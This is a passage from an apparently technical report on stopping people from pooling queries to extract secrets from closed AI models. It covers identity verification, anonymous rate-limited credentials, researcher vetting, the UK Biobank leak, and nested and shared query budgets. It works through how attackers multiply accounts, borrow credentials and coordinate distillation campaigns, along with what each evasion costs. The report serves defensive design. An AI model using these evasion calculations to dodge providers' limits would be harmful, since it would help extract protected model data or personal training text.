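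An institutional login relies on checks that a university has already made. The researcher signs in on the university's own page, and the university sends the laboratory a signed message confirming that she works there. The message can include an identifier that stays the same at every login, and the laboratory can apply its limit to that identifier. This takes the researcher almost no effort. However, someone with posts at two universities can have two identifiers, and someone who changes jobs gets a new one. The laboratory also has to trust each university to be careful about giving logins to visitors and closing those of people who have left.

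An ORCID iD is a permanent number that distinguishes a researcher from others with the same name. Anyone with an e-mail address can register one for free, so having one proves very little. Its record can be more useful, especially entries added by a publisher or university. Building a convincing record for a second iD would take years, but a new doctoral student may not have such a record yet.

### Assurance levels

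The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the most detailed current rules for identity checks, mainly for federal agencies and the companies that verify people for them. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divide the work into three steps. Resolution collects enough details, such as a name, date of birth and passport number, to pick out one individual. Validation checks that the documents are genuine and the details correct. Verification checks that the applicant is the person the documents belong to.

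The guidelines grade documents and other evidence as fair, strong or superior, and define three identity assurance levels (IALs):

| Level | Evidence | Where the check takes place | What it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece, at least fair | Online or on site | Automated sign-ups and invented identities |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | Online or on site | Also targeted attacks, basic forgery and stolen documents |
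| IAL3 | As for IAL2, plus a biometric sample such as a fingerprint | On site, with a trained agent present or on video | Also more sophisticated forgery, theft and deception |

A higher level of identity verification gives more confidence about who someone is, but not about how many accounts she has. Temoshok and colleagues advise providers against giving one person several accounts but do not forbid it. A provider that allows it must keep a record of all accounts that share a government identifier or the same core details, and review them for fraud.

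A laboratory that hires a verification company therefore needs an identifier that stays the same when the same person applies twice, as well as a "pass" for each applicant. A passport number alone is not enough, because the person could apply again with a driving licence, which has a different number, or a renewed passport, which may have a new one. Names and dates of birth help to link these documents.

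Face recognition can also connect applications made with different documents, but searching a database is much harder than comparing one face with one passport photo. The guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues allow one false match in 10,000 for single comparisons. If a service with 10,000 users compared every new applicant with all of them at that error rate, and the errors were independent, about 63% of new applicants would falsely match somebody. The guidelines set a separate limit for database searches of one false alarm per 1,000 searches. A person must review any match before the provider turns an applicant away, because the match may be the applicant's twin.

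Under that limit, a research programme with 200 applicants would probably have no false alarms, while a service with 10 million new users could have 10,000 to review. Small programmes can therefore run duplicate searches more easily than public services can. But the guidelines make such searches optional, and their biometric rules don't limit how often a search may miss someone who is already enrolled, which is the error that would let a Sybil account through.

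Forgery also undermines the search for duplicates, because an invented person matches no earlier account. Temoshok and colleagues warn that every type of remote check is in some way vulnerable to forged images and video, and that live capture helps but does not solve the problem. An automated document checker can meet their standard while accepting up to one in ten of the fraudulent documents in a test. Their guidelines therefore require the provider to check the applicant's details against official or other reliable records as well. Meeting applicants in person makes forgery harder, but researchers may have to travel. In-person meetings also give the provider's staff a chance to collude with applicants, so the guidelines require controls against that.

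### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

Anthropic and OpenAI each let one phone number verify up to three accounts. Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* requires a phone check for every new Claude account. OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* applies the limit to the check before an account creates its first API key, the code that lets a program use the service. Under either rule, a principal who wants 15 accounts needs only five numbers. Neither company accepts landlines or internet phone numbers, which OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* associates with more fraud and abuse.

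OpenAI generally deletes a phone number from its records 30 days after the user permanently deletes their ChatGPT account, unless it had disabled the account for breaking its rules. This is good for privacy, but a research programme with query budgets that never reset would have to keep a record of how much each person had used, even after they closed their account.

OpenAI's rule for identity documents is much stricter. According to *API Organization Verification*, the company may require identity verification before giving access to certain models or features. The applicant needs an original government document and, if OpenAI asks, a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block people who try to verify more.

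The rule used to be looser. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that in April 2025 each document could verify one organisation every 90 days. That was a rate limit of about four organisations a year, whereas the present limit never resets. The present limit also applies to the individual rather than the document, although OpenAI does not explain how it recognises someone who returns with a different document.

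The stricter rule covers only part of the service, because people who fail the check keep the access they already had. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* adds that the company occasionally asks other users for identity documents and makes no exceptions. These checks do not establish that someone is a researcher, and OpenAI does not accept student cards or employee badges.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar check, which the company is introducing for "a few use cases". Applicants need a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, a verification company, collects and stores the images. Anthropic doesn't state a limit on how many accounts one document can verify. It may enforce one anyway, since the check is partly meant to prevent abuse, but outsiders can't rely on that. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude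 Capabilities via Persona* reports that Anthropic had also not said how many users would face the check.

These rules apply to the companies' ordinary products. OpenAI's rule shows that a large provider is willing to limit each person to one verification, but neither company has published figures on how many duplicate accounts its checks prevent.

### Enforcing a limit without names

All of these checks reveal something about the applicant, and a researcher who looks for flaws in a company's model may not want to give that company her passport. Adler and colleagues propose an alternative, personhood credentials, which prove that the holder is a real person and reveal nothing else about her. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and neither the issuer nor the services that accept it can trace what she does with it elsewhere.

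Suppose a group of universities issues these credentials and Leila applies. The issuer checks her passport and finds that nobody has used it for a credential before. Leila's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials and notes that the passport has been used, without recording which key belongs to it. (It also has to avoid recording exact times, which could reveal the connection.)

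When Leila opens an account with a laboratory, her phone combines her secret key, k, with the laboratory's name to produce a tag:

$$t = F(k, \text{laboratory}).$$

The function F always gives the same tag for the same inputs, but nobody can work backwards from the tag to the key. Leila's phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the tag comes from a key on the issuer's list without revealing anything more, including which key it is. The laboratory stores the tag. If Leila tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same tag and the laboratory refuses. She would have a different tag at another laboratory, so the two companies could not tell from their tags that they had the same user.

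An anonymous rate-limited credential can apply the same idea to each query by adding a counter. For a limit of L queries a month, the tag for query number i is

$$t_i = F(k, \text{laboratory}, \text{month}, i), \qquad 1 \le i \le L.$$

With each query, Leila's phone proves that the tag comes from a valid key and that i is between 1 and L, without revealing i. If L is 10,000, she has 10,000 different tags for March. Once she has used them all, she would have to reuse a number, which produces a tag the laboratory has already stored, or choose a number above 10,000, for which she can't produce a valid proof. Either way, the laboratory refuses the query without learning who sent it. In April she gets a new set of tags. If the formula left out the month, she would never get new tags, and the rate limit would become a fixed query budget.

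With one tag per account, the laboratory doesn't know Leila's name but can see that all her queries come from the same person. A new tag for every query gives her more privacy, but the laboratory can no longer link her queries, so it can't notice when she asks two questions that are harmless separately but revealing together. A budget that depends on a user's earlier questions, like the one for genomic beacons, therefore needs one tag per account.

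### Lent, multiple and lost credentials

A credential proves that its holder once passed the issuer's check, but not that the same person is using it now. If people can secretly lend their credentials, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear, where real people pass checks on behalf of automated users. They suggest that issuers let credentials expire quickly or regularly check that the original holder still has them. Neither measure stops a willing lender, who can renew the credential or repeat the check herself.

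Someone who lends her credential risks losing her own access, because a laboratory that discovers the loan can suspend her tag. That risk would deter a researcher who needs the model for her work, but not someone who has no interest in studying a model's activations and is glad to be paid for a credential she doesn't use. Proof of personhood alone therefore protects a research programme less well than proof that also shows the holder has a research reason for access.

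Even without lending, one person can have several credentials if there are several issuers. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer would have great power over who can take part online, and people who distrusted it would have no alternative. They argue that limiting each person to a few credentials still prevents large-scale deception.

The compromise works less well for query limits. If the laboratory in the running example accepts credentials from five issuers, one person could open five accounts and collect the secret in three months instead of 15. The laboratory could compensate by cutting each account from 10,000 queries a month to 2,000, but an honest researcher with a single credential would then lose 80% of her allowance. Accepting only one issuer avoids this but excludes anyone who can't or won't use that issuer.

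Lost credentials create a different problem. If Leila loses her phone, the issuer knows that someone has already used her passport but not which key to cancel. She loses access if the issuer refuses to replace the credential, but she could have two accounts if it issues a new one, because the old key may still work. Adler and colleagues suggest back-up codes, encrypted records that let the issuer find the right key, or short expiry dates, so that someone who loses a credential doesn't wait long for the next one.

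Short expiry dates can undermine a permanent query budget. If each new credential comes with a new secret key, it also produces new tags, which the laboratory cannot link to the old ones. With credentials that last three months, a total budget of 10,000 queries would become 40,000 a year. To prevent this, renewal would have to preserve the old secret or some other proof of past use, which a person who has lost her credential may be unable to provide.

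Adler and colleagues set out requirements and possible designs but don't report results from a trial. The cryptographic methods they build on are well established. The strength of the limit depends on how many people would lend a credential, and for how much money, which they don't establish.

### What a check adds to the cost of an attack

In the attacker's cost formula, C = Ap + Qc, a stricter identity check raises p, the price of an account. Two example prices are $1 and $1,000. The $1 price is realistic for a phone check, since a working verification would cost about $1.24 without refunds, at the average American price and the lower of the two success rates in the Cambridge researchers' test. The $1,000 price is invented, and might represent paying a real person to pass a document check and hand over the account.

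The attack in the running example needs 150,000 queries, which cost $1,500 at one cent each. The totals are:

| Limit and waiting time | Accounts needed | Total at $1 per account | Total at $1,000 per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 a month, one month | 15 | $1,515 | $16,500 |
| 10,000 a month, three months | 5 | $1,505 | $6,500 |
| 10,000 a month, 15 months | 1 | $1,501 | $2,500 |
| 10,000 in total, any wait | 15 | $1,515 | $16,500 |

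If each account costs $1, the accounts add 1% or less to the cost of the queries, so the identity check has little effect. If each costs $1,000, a one-month attack costs 11 times as much as the queries alone. An attacker can avoid most of that increase by using fewer accounts and waiting for their query budgets to reset, unless the budgets are permanent. A strict identity check and a permanent budget are much more effective together than either is alone.

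An honest researcher doesn't pay the $1,000, because she can pass the check with a passport she already owns. But even $1,000 may be too little to deter a principal. One who values the secret at $100,000 would profit from a one-month attack unless accounts cost more than about $6,600 each.

Expensive accounts would matter more to an operation that treats them as disposable. The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic described in June used almost 25,000 accounts, which would cost about $25 million at $1,000 each. If the operators used each account more heavily, at the September peak rate, about 750 accounts could produce the same traffic for $750,000, though replacing each banned account would cost another $1,000 instead of $1.

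If a secret fits within one account's allowance, as a model's width does when the service returns full output scores, p makes almost no difference, because the principal could pass the identity check under his own name.

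## Vetting researchers and holding institutions responsible

An identity check establishes who an applicant is. Vetting also assesses why she wants access, whether she can handle it, and who will answer for her if something goes wrong. Suppose Leila applies to study how a closed model represents false statements. The laboratory can read her research plan and ask why she needs gradients from every layer when activations from one might be enough. It can also review her earlier work, ask her university to confirm that it employs her, and require her to declare her funders and any work for a rival developer.

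Vetting makes false research groups harder to set up. A principal who wants 15 accounts needs 15 plausible research plans, and in a programme with only 40 groups, one reviewer could read every plan and notice that several ask for the same data. Vetting can also give the laboratory someone to sanction. If the laboratory closes Leila's account, she may not mind much, because she keeps the answers she has already collected, but her university will mind if ten other groups there lose access too.

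### The Five Safes

Organisations that share sensitive data often plan their controls with the Five Safes, a framework that began at the UK's Office for National Statistics in 2003. An inquiry report from UK Biobank (2026), a charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, describes how the charity applied the framework. The last column of the table lists what a laboratory might do instead.

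| Heading | UK Biobank's original approach | Possible equivalent for a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data | Remove names and other identifiers | Return only the layers or scores the study needs |
| Safe projects | Approve only health research in the public interest | Approve a specific research question |
| Safe people | Vet every researcher | Check competence, affiliation and conflicts of interest |
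| Safe settings | Require secure storage by contract | Keep the answers on the laboratory's servers |
| Safe outputs | Review researchers' publications | Check files before they leave the servers |

Vetting covers only projects and people. Controls under the other three headings are meant to limit the damage when a vetted person breaks the rules, but UK Biobank's original approach to settings and outputs also depended on researchers keeping their promises. Researchers downloaded the data to their own computers, and reviewing publications can't reveal a copy that nobody publishes.

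The UK government still recommends the framework. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) reports that the government's new guidance on human genomic data focuses on it.

### Three vetting systems compared

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) vets researchers who want genomic data. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers get data from the largest online platforms and search engines. AI laboratories have their own programmes that give selected users more access than the public.

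| | NIH genomic data | EU platform data | AI laboratories in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | A senior investigator, through an institution | A researcher at a research organisation | An individual or company, or an evaluator the laboratory invites |
| Who decides | The institution's signing official, then an NIH committee | A national regulator | The laboratory |
| What they sign | An agreement between investigator, institution and NIH | Commitments in the application, plus any access conditions | The laboratory's terms or a separate contract |
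| What the overseer monitors | Annual reports and reported incidents | Whether the researcher still meets the conditions | Use of the model, and whatever the contract covers |
| Main penalty | Loss of access, sometimes for collaborators too | Loss of access | Loss of access, or what the contract provides |

At NIH, an investigator logs in, selects datasets and fills in an application. According to NIH's *Starting Point to Applying for dbGaP Data*, the application goes first to her institution's signing official and then to an NIH data access committee. The agreement takes effect when the committee approves the request, and NIH names both the investigator and the institution as parties to it. FaceBase, a repository for data on the development of the face and skull, also requires signatures from both the investigator and the institution, and does not let technicians, postdoctoral researchers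 or graduate students make the request themselves.

An approval can cover a whole team. NIH (2018) counted staff and trainees under the investigator's direct supervision as approved users, bound by the same terms. This avoids some of the confusion over who counted as "you" under ImageNet's submission limit.

Law Insider's *Requester and Approved User Responsibilities*, an undated copy of what appear to be NIH's terms, limits each approval to one year. The investigator must then renew the project or close it, and the institution must confirm that it has destroyed the data from a closed project. If either fails to do so, NIH may end all current access and bar the investigator, her staff and her collaborators from making new requests. Repeated violations can lead to measures against the institution.

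NIH depends heavily on researchers to report their own mistakes. The *Genomic Data User Code of Conduct* requires them to report accidental releases and security breaches, and NIH has published a table of incidents and its responses. The table covers only known incidents, so it can't show how many users broke the rules undetected among the 42,292 access requests NIH had approved by July 2018. FedTech's *Why Agencies Handling Genomic Data Need Identity-Focused Access Governance* (2026) reports that government auditors found significant security gaps in All of Us, NIH's large health study. NIH agreed to add safeguards that prevent people from downloading participants' individual records.

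Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the regulator in the country where a platform is established, rather than the platform, decides whether a researcher can have access to its data. An applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and be able to keep the data secure. The applicant must also request only data that the project needs, study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and commit to publishing the results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative.

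The European Commission's delegated act of 2025 sets out the procedure and lets the regulator specify how researchers get access, for example by restricting them to a secure computing environment. The regulator can investigate a researcher after a tip or on its own initiative, and must end her access if she no longer meets the conditions. The Digital Services Act's large fines apply to platforms, so a researcher who misuses data faces penalties mainly under other laws, such as data protection law.

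AI laboratories decide for themselves who gets access to their models. In February 2026 OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security specialists more freedom to use its models for defensive work. Individuals verify their identity, companies can request access for a team, and OpenAI invites some researchers to use more permissive models. Participants must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, and OpenAI uses automated monitoring to detect signs of misuse. Anthropic selected the organisations that received Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the general public. The evaluators embedded at both companies work under individual agreements, whose penalties are not public.

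A laboratory knows its own model best and can act quickly if it suspects theft. But it also has a conflict of interest, because it could turn away a researcher whose findings might embarrass it and give security as the reason. The EU approach reduces this problem. A single regulator that received every application concerning a model could also compare them, which would help against coalitions. But it would need the laboratory's help to judge which harmless-looking requests become dangerous when combined.

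### What approval Aleksandr Kogan had

Aleksandr Kogan's misuse of Facebook data, the best-known case involving an academic, is often described as a failure of vetting. Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz on Facebook in 2014. About 270,000 people installed the app. At the time, apps could also collect information about their users' friends, and Facebook later estimated that the quiz might have reached the data of 87 million people. Kogan's company passed data to SCL, parent of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

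Kogan had Facebook's permission as an app developer. In March 2018 the company said he had obtained the data legitimately, through the channels open to all developers, but had broken its rules by passing it on. Under those channels, users had to agree when they installed an app, but Facebook did not have to assess a research plan and Cambridge did not have to sign anything. Facebook announced a stricter review of apps in April 2014 and has said it refused Kogan's request for wider permissions the following month. Existing apps could keep their old access for another year, so the refusal did not stop his quiz.

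The university had not approved the project as research either. In 2015 a Cambridge ethics panel rejected Kogan's application to use the app's data for academic work, the Guardian reported in 2018. The panel made that decision after the transfer to SCL, but it suggests that a university with a formal role might have objected.

The case is therefore weak evidence that vetting fails, because nobody vetted Kogan for this purpose. It is better evidence that a researcher's university post doesn't make the university responsible for what he does. The agreement with Facebook covered his app and his company, and no signing official at Cambridge could refuse the project or stood to lose anything if it went wrong. NIH's procedure would have required a signing official, although a signature would not have physically prevented Kogan from copying the data afterwards.

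Facebook's contract banned passing data to others, but this did not prevent the transfer. Kogan later told British MPs that Facebook hadn't enforced its policy. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015. It removed the app and obtained written assurances that the recipients had deleted the data, but in March 2018 it said it had received reports that some of the data still existed.

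### UK Biobank data offered for sale

UK Biobank vetted its researchers. Its staff checked that each institution had a record of genuine health research and that each applicant worked for a recognised organisation, and they screened both against sanctions lists. The institution also had to sign a contract. Some of the checks may have been shallow. *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, claims that UK Biobank accepted applicants' stated nationalities without checking them.

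In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity found more than 160 listings that mentioned it. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer data about individual participants. UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins, confirmed in *A message to our participants* that the data came from researchers at three academic institutions and called the listings a clear breach of contract. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

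In June, the inquiry found that people without approval had taken the volunteers' medical data at two approved institutions. A postgraduate at the Second Xiangya Hospital who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, and a temporary employee at Tongji Hospital had used a registered researcher's account. The first official description had made this sound like a failure to vet institutions. According to Financial Express' *Medical data of half a million British volunteers put up for sale*, the UK technology minister told Parliament that it was "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organisation."

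Exporting the data was not legitimate either, because UK Biobank's rules forbade researchers to take participants' records away. Since 2024 it had required almost all researchers to work on its own online platform. They could still download their results, and nobody checked whether these files contained the original records. UK Biobank believes that the people involved altered the data to get it out this way.

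The third listing is still partly unexplained. It included a screenshot of participant codes that UK Biobank had given to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The hospital then obtained details of a dataset from the seller, but UK Biobank traced that dataset to a different project, led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank banned Beijing Chao-Yang and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital, and said it might reconsider after the investigation.

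These accounts come mostly from the institutions, which had reasons to blame an outsider or a junior colleague. UK Biobank says it can't verify them independently. If they are accurate, better vetting of the registered researchers would probably have made little difference, but stronger login checks might have helped. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reports that the reopened platform will require two-factor authentication and log people out after 15 minutes of inactivity. Neither measure stops a researcher from deliberately letting a colleague use her session.

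Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that UK Biobank will review the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and institutions. UK Biobank is also adding a checkpoint for every file that leaves its platform. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre considers keeping individual records on the platform the most important change, because the old arrangement was "built on trust."

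With a closed model, an unvetted person could use a borrowed login to collect answers for a coalition without exceeding the account's query limit.

### What a contract can do about collusion

A contract can forbid researchers to pool the answers they get from a model, whether or not the laboratory's software can detect it. UK Biobank's contract, for example, lets an institution use data only for the approved project and forbids it to give, sell or transfer the data to anyone without authorisation.

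A laboratory could adapt this rule, but it would have to define what researchers may share, because a complete ban would stop ordinary science. The contract might let Leila publish how accurately her classifier recognised false statements but forbid her to pass on the thousands of activations she used to train it. Two groups could ask permission to combine their activations, and the laboratory could then treat them as one project with one budget. Colleagues who share data by habit would at least know to ask.

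Contracts can also include ways to check compliance. UK Biobank requires institutions to confirm every year that everyone with access is registered, and to declare any affiliated organisations and outside companies that process the data. It compares each publication's author list with the registered researchers and asks for an explanation if they don't match. A laboratory could do the same with little effort. This would catch collaborators who openly pool answers without realising that they need permission, but not people who hide what they are doing.

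An audit right goes further by letting the operator inspect how an institution stores and uses the data. But an audit that finds no forbidden files on a university's computers does not rule out copies elsewhere. Tongji Hospital said it had inspected every storage device that the temporary employee used and found no other UK Biobank data, but it could inspect only the devices it knew about.

Suspending a whole institution can make the penalty large enough to deter collusion. Suppose a research group expects to gain $20,000 from secretly pooling answers and thinks the chance of being caught is 1 in 10. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if being caught costs more than $200,000, so losing one account worth $15,000 is far too little. If the laboratory would suspend all 20 groups at the university, each with access worth $15,000, the university would lose $300,000.

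The figures are invented. The university bears most of that loss, rather than the group that broke the rules. The threat works only if the university gets its researchers to comply, for example by training them, keeping a register of who holds answers, or disciplining people who share them. Florida State University makes investigators sign its own form before they use NIH data, so they make a promise to their employer as well as to NIH. The form states that violations may lead to loss of access and other penalties.

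A collective penalty also harms people who did nothing wrong. This is unfair, and it may make a laboratory reluctant to penalize an important university. Researchers who expect this reluctance have less reason to fear being caught.

The operator must also decide how broadly to define an institution. The Second Xiangya Hospital belongs to Central South University, which has its own approved projects. UK Biobank banned the hospital and sought assurances from the university. A narrow definition lets a banned group apply again through another department, while a broad one can punish thousands of people who have never met the offender.

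Holding an institution responsible works best when the institution still wants something. When UK Biobank prepared to reopen its platform, Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers that only those who had met their duties on training, reporting and data deletion would get access. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds that a researcher's institution must also be fully compliant. A scientist waiting to resume her work therefore has a reason to press colleagues at her institution to delete their old files.

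### Where enforcement stops

The threat of losing future access has little effect on institutions that have finished their work and don't plan to use the data again. By June 2026, about 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted UK Biobank data after their contracts ended. They still have a duty to delete it, though many may have forgotten to reply. An AI laboratory would face the same problem with researchers who had already collected all the answers they wanted.

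Foreign law can make a contract hard to enforce even when the operator knows who signed it. UK Biobank hired a Chinese law firm and sought help from the British government to deal with the listings, and the British and Chinese governments then supported Alibaba's removal of them. The UK data protection regulator is considering whether someone outside UK Biobank committed a criminal offence. If the suspects are in China, a British investigator can't simply search their homes or seize their computers. UK Biobank controlled the platform, so it could ban the hospitals without anyone's permission, but it could not retrieve a copy of the data from a seller's hard drive.

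A laboratory could accept applicants only from countries where it can enforce its contracts. That would exclude many honest scientists, and it would not prevent an approved researcher from sending files abroad.

Staff who leave are hard to hold accountable in any country. A student or temporary employee may never have signed the contract, and her former institution can't discipline her after she has gone. The institution can remove her login on her last day and require her to return her files, but if she has kept a private copy, a later suspension punishes the institution for something it no longer controls. An individual agreement that continues after employment lets the laboratory sue her, but it can recover only what she can pay, and anyone who bought the answers from her won't have signed the agreement.

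## Counting use across accounts

To limit how many answers can be pooled, a laboratory has to count what several accounts receive together as well as what each receives alone. It can't retrieve answers that are already on a former employee's laptop.

### Nested budgets

Under nested budgets, the server answers a query only if the account, its institution and the whole programme all have queries left, and it then counts the query against all three budgets. Suppose Leila's group has used 12,000 of its 29,999 queries, her university has used 59,990 of 60,000, and all the groups together have used 110,000 of 149,999. If she asks for 20 answers, the server refuses because her university has only ten left, even though her group has used less than half its allowance.

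The highest counter is the global budget, one cap on everything the laboratory releases to all accounts. It requires no assumption about who works with whom. In the running example, 150,000 different answers reveal the secret, so a permanent global budget of 149,999 protects it even if all 40 groups work together or one principal runs 1,000 false accounts. But an equal split leaves each group just under 3,750 queries in total, which it would use up in 11 days at the original pace of 10,000 a month.

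The laboratory can be more generous if it gives up the global budget and assumes that at most c groups will pool their answers. If Q is the number of answers that reveal the secret, the cap for each group, B, then has to satisfy

$$B < \frac{Q}{c}.$$

With c = 5, each group may have just under 30,000 queries, eight times as many as under the equal split.

| Largest coalition assumed | Cap per group, in total | What all 40 groups could collect |
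|---|---|---|
| 1 group | 149,999 | about 6 million |
| 5 groups | 29,999 | about 1.2 million |
| 10 groups | 14,999 | about 600,000 |
| 40 groups | 3,749 | 149,960 |

If the laboratory assumes that at most five groups will collude and a sixth joins them, the six can collect almost 180,000 answers, which is more than enough. The researchers benefit from the larger cap, while the laboratory bears the risk that its assumption is wrong. If the secret is personal text in the training data, the risk falls on the people the text describes, who had no say in choosing c. A laboratory might reasonably take more risk with its own trade secrets than with other people's records.

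Publication makes c hard to estimate, because anyone can add published answers to their own. If groups have published P answers, the rule becomes cB + P < Q. With 50,000 published answers and c = 5, the cap falls from just under 30,000 to just under 20,000. A laboratory that encourages researchers to publish their raw data therefore has to count those answers against everyone's limit.

The same rule works for institutions. If the laboratory expects everyone at a university to share, but no more than two universities to share with each other, each university's total must stay below 75,000. Two groups at a small university could then have almost 37,500 queries each, while 20 groups at a large one would have fewer than 3,750 each.

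A global counter can also skip some repeated queries that a group counter should count. If the service returns exact answers and Leila repeats a query that Bob's group has already made, the server should count it against her group's limit, because she has learned something new. It needn't count the query against the global limit, because a coalition of both groups would learn nothing new. Replication studies would then use very little of the global limit. This doesn't work if the service adds fresh noise each time, since a coalition could average the answers to reduce the noise.

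### Limits by researcher and by type of data

A single total per group treats output scores and gradients alike, although one gradient can reveal much more than one score. *DProvDB*, a 2023 system for databases with several analysts, keeps a table with a row for each analyst and a column for each view of the data. A view is a set of counts, such as the number of people of each age, gender and level of education. Each cell records the total leakage, measured in ε, that the analyst has caused through that view. The administrator sets a limit for each row, each column and the whole table, and the system rejects any query that would exceed any of these limits.

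A laboratory could use kinds of internal data as its columns. In this invented example, each number is a quantity of leakage, and the totals are simple sums:

| | Activations | Output scores | Group total | Group limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila's group | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Bob's group | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Cem's group | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total for the data | 4 | 4 | 8 | |
| Limit for the data | 5 | 6 | | 10 overall |

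Bob's group has reached its limit and can't make any more requests. Leila makes a 1-unit request for activations, and the server answers because the new totals of 4 for her group, 5 for activations and 9 overall are within their limits. The server refuses a similar request from Cem because the limit for activations has been reached, even though his group has plenty of room. He can still make a 1-unit request for output scores, which would use up the overall budget.

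The column limits would let a laboratory be strict about gradients without restricting everything else. The overall limit is harder to adapt because adding up leakage from different columns requires a common unit. In a database that unit is ε, but nobody has agreed on one for a model's weights. A laboratory might therefore have to use separate column limits and accept that they don't cover a coalition that combines several kinds of data.

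Zhang and He designed the rows partly to make access fair. In earlier systems with one shared budget, an outside analyst who asked first could use it all up before the organisation's own staff asked anything. *DProvDB* gives every analyst a privilege level from 1 to 10 and is designed to divide the budget in proportion, so an analyst at level 8 would get four times as much as one at level 2. A research programme could base the levels on how thoroughly it had vetted each group. *DProvDB* can also make the column totals grow more slowly by giving analysts answers with correlated noise.

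### How one group's queries affect another's

A shared budget protects the secret by making each group's access depend on what the others have done. This creates two problems, which *Big Bird* analyses for Attribution, a proposed web standard for measuring advertisements.

When researchers share a query budget, a refusal can also reveal information. Suppose Bob asks whether a certain document was in a model's training data, and makes 1,000 further queries only if the noisy answer is yes. If Leila's query is then refused because the budget is used up, and she knows Bob's plan, she can infer that his answer was probably yes. *Big Bird* proves that in the worst case, the amount one querier can learn this way grows in proportion to the number of queriers.

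New data can have a similar effect if it depends on earlier answers. For example, a news site might choose between showing a shoe advertisement and a hat advertisement based on bids that depend on both shops' previous results. The hat shop's next measurements then carry traces of what the shoe shop learned. The rough equivalent for a laboratory would be a new model version that repairs a weakness Bob's group had found. In both cases a global guarantee still holds, because it covers everything that all queriers receive. *Big Bird* therefore recommends basing the privacy guarantee on the global budget and using individual limits as engineering constraints.

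The other problem is that an attacker can exhaust the shared budget to lock everyone else out. In the Attribution system, any website can ask a browser for reports about the advertisements its user saw. Suppose the browser has a shared budget of 8 for each week's data and lets each site use 1. An attacker who owns eight domains could use up that budget in a single visit. The browser would then send honest advertisers empty reports about that week, which would make their statistics less accurate.

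Limiting each site more tightly doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can register more domains. *Big Bird* instead ties the budget to real users' actions. It observes that honest advertising uses the budget in two stages. A site that displays an advertisement creates the potential for leakage, and a later purchase on another site turns some of that potential into actual leakage. *Big Bird* sets quotas for both kinds of site and limits how many sites' quotas one user action, such as a click, can activate.

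If each click can activate only two quotas, the owner of the eight domains needs four clicks to empty the budget in the example. With 100 domains, he still gets only two quotas per click. The damage therefore depends on how many genuine user actions he can attract. A popular malicious site can still do harm, but registering more domains adds little.

*Big Bird* proves limits on the damage and reports that, in tests on real advertising data, the design kept the system useful for honest queriers under attack. The draft standard's editors had treated the risk of exhaustion as an obstacle to wider review, and the draft has since adopted the paper's method. Two of the editors also worked on the paper, so the adoption is not an independent endorsement.

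A laboratory's research programme isn't open to anyone who registers a domain, but ordinary, hard-working groups could cause the same problem there. With a global budget of 149,999 queries and a cap of 29,999 per group, five groups could use 149,995 and leave four for the other 35. The global budget would still protect the secret, but the group caps would do little to share access fairly.

The laboratory could reserve 1,000 queries for each group, which would take 40,000 from the global budget and leave 109,999 for whoever asked first. It could also release the budget gradually, at 12,500 queries a month for a year, so that it had time to notice if a few groups were taking most of it. An approved research project could serve the same purpose as the user's click. If only a new project can open a new allowance, adding accounts to an existing project doesn't increase the number of queries it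 can make.

### Finding accounts that belong together

Account linking means inferring that several accounts belong to one principal or act together. A laboratory can then give those accounts a shared budget without reducing anyone else's.

Evidence that accounts are linked can come from how people sign up, how they connect and what they ask. Two accounts may share a payment card or phone number, connect from the same network address, be active at the same times of day, or send requests with the same unusual software settings. Their questions can also reveal a coalition. In its February post on distillation, Anthropic gave an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Such a prompt looks innocent on its own but becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

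To form groups, an operator can score every pair of accounts by the evidence they share and link the pairs that score above a threshold. If account A is linked to B and B to C, all three go into one group, even if A and C have nothing in common. This helps to find a principal who never uses the same detail on more than two accounts. But it could also group every researcher at a university because they share a network address, so the operator has to give little weight to details that many unrelated people share.

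An operator can fail to link accounts that belong to the same principal, which leaves that principal with several allowances, or link two honest groups by mistake, which makes them share one. If the operator treats every link as proof of fraud, the mistaken link gets both groups banned instead.

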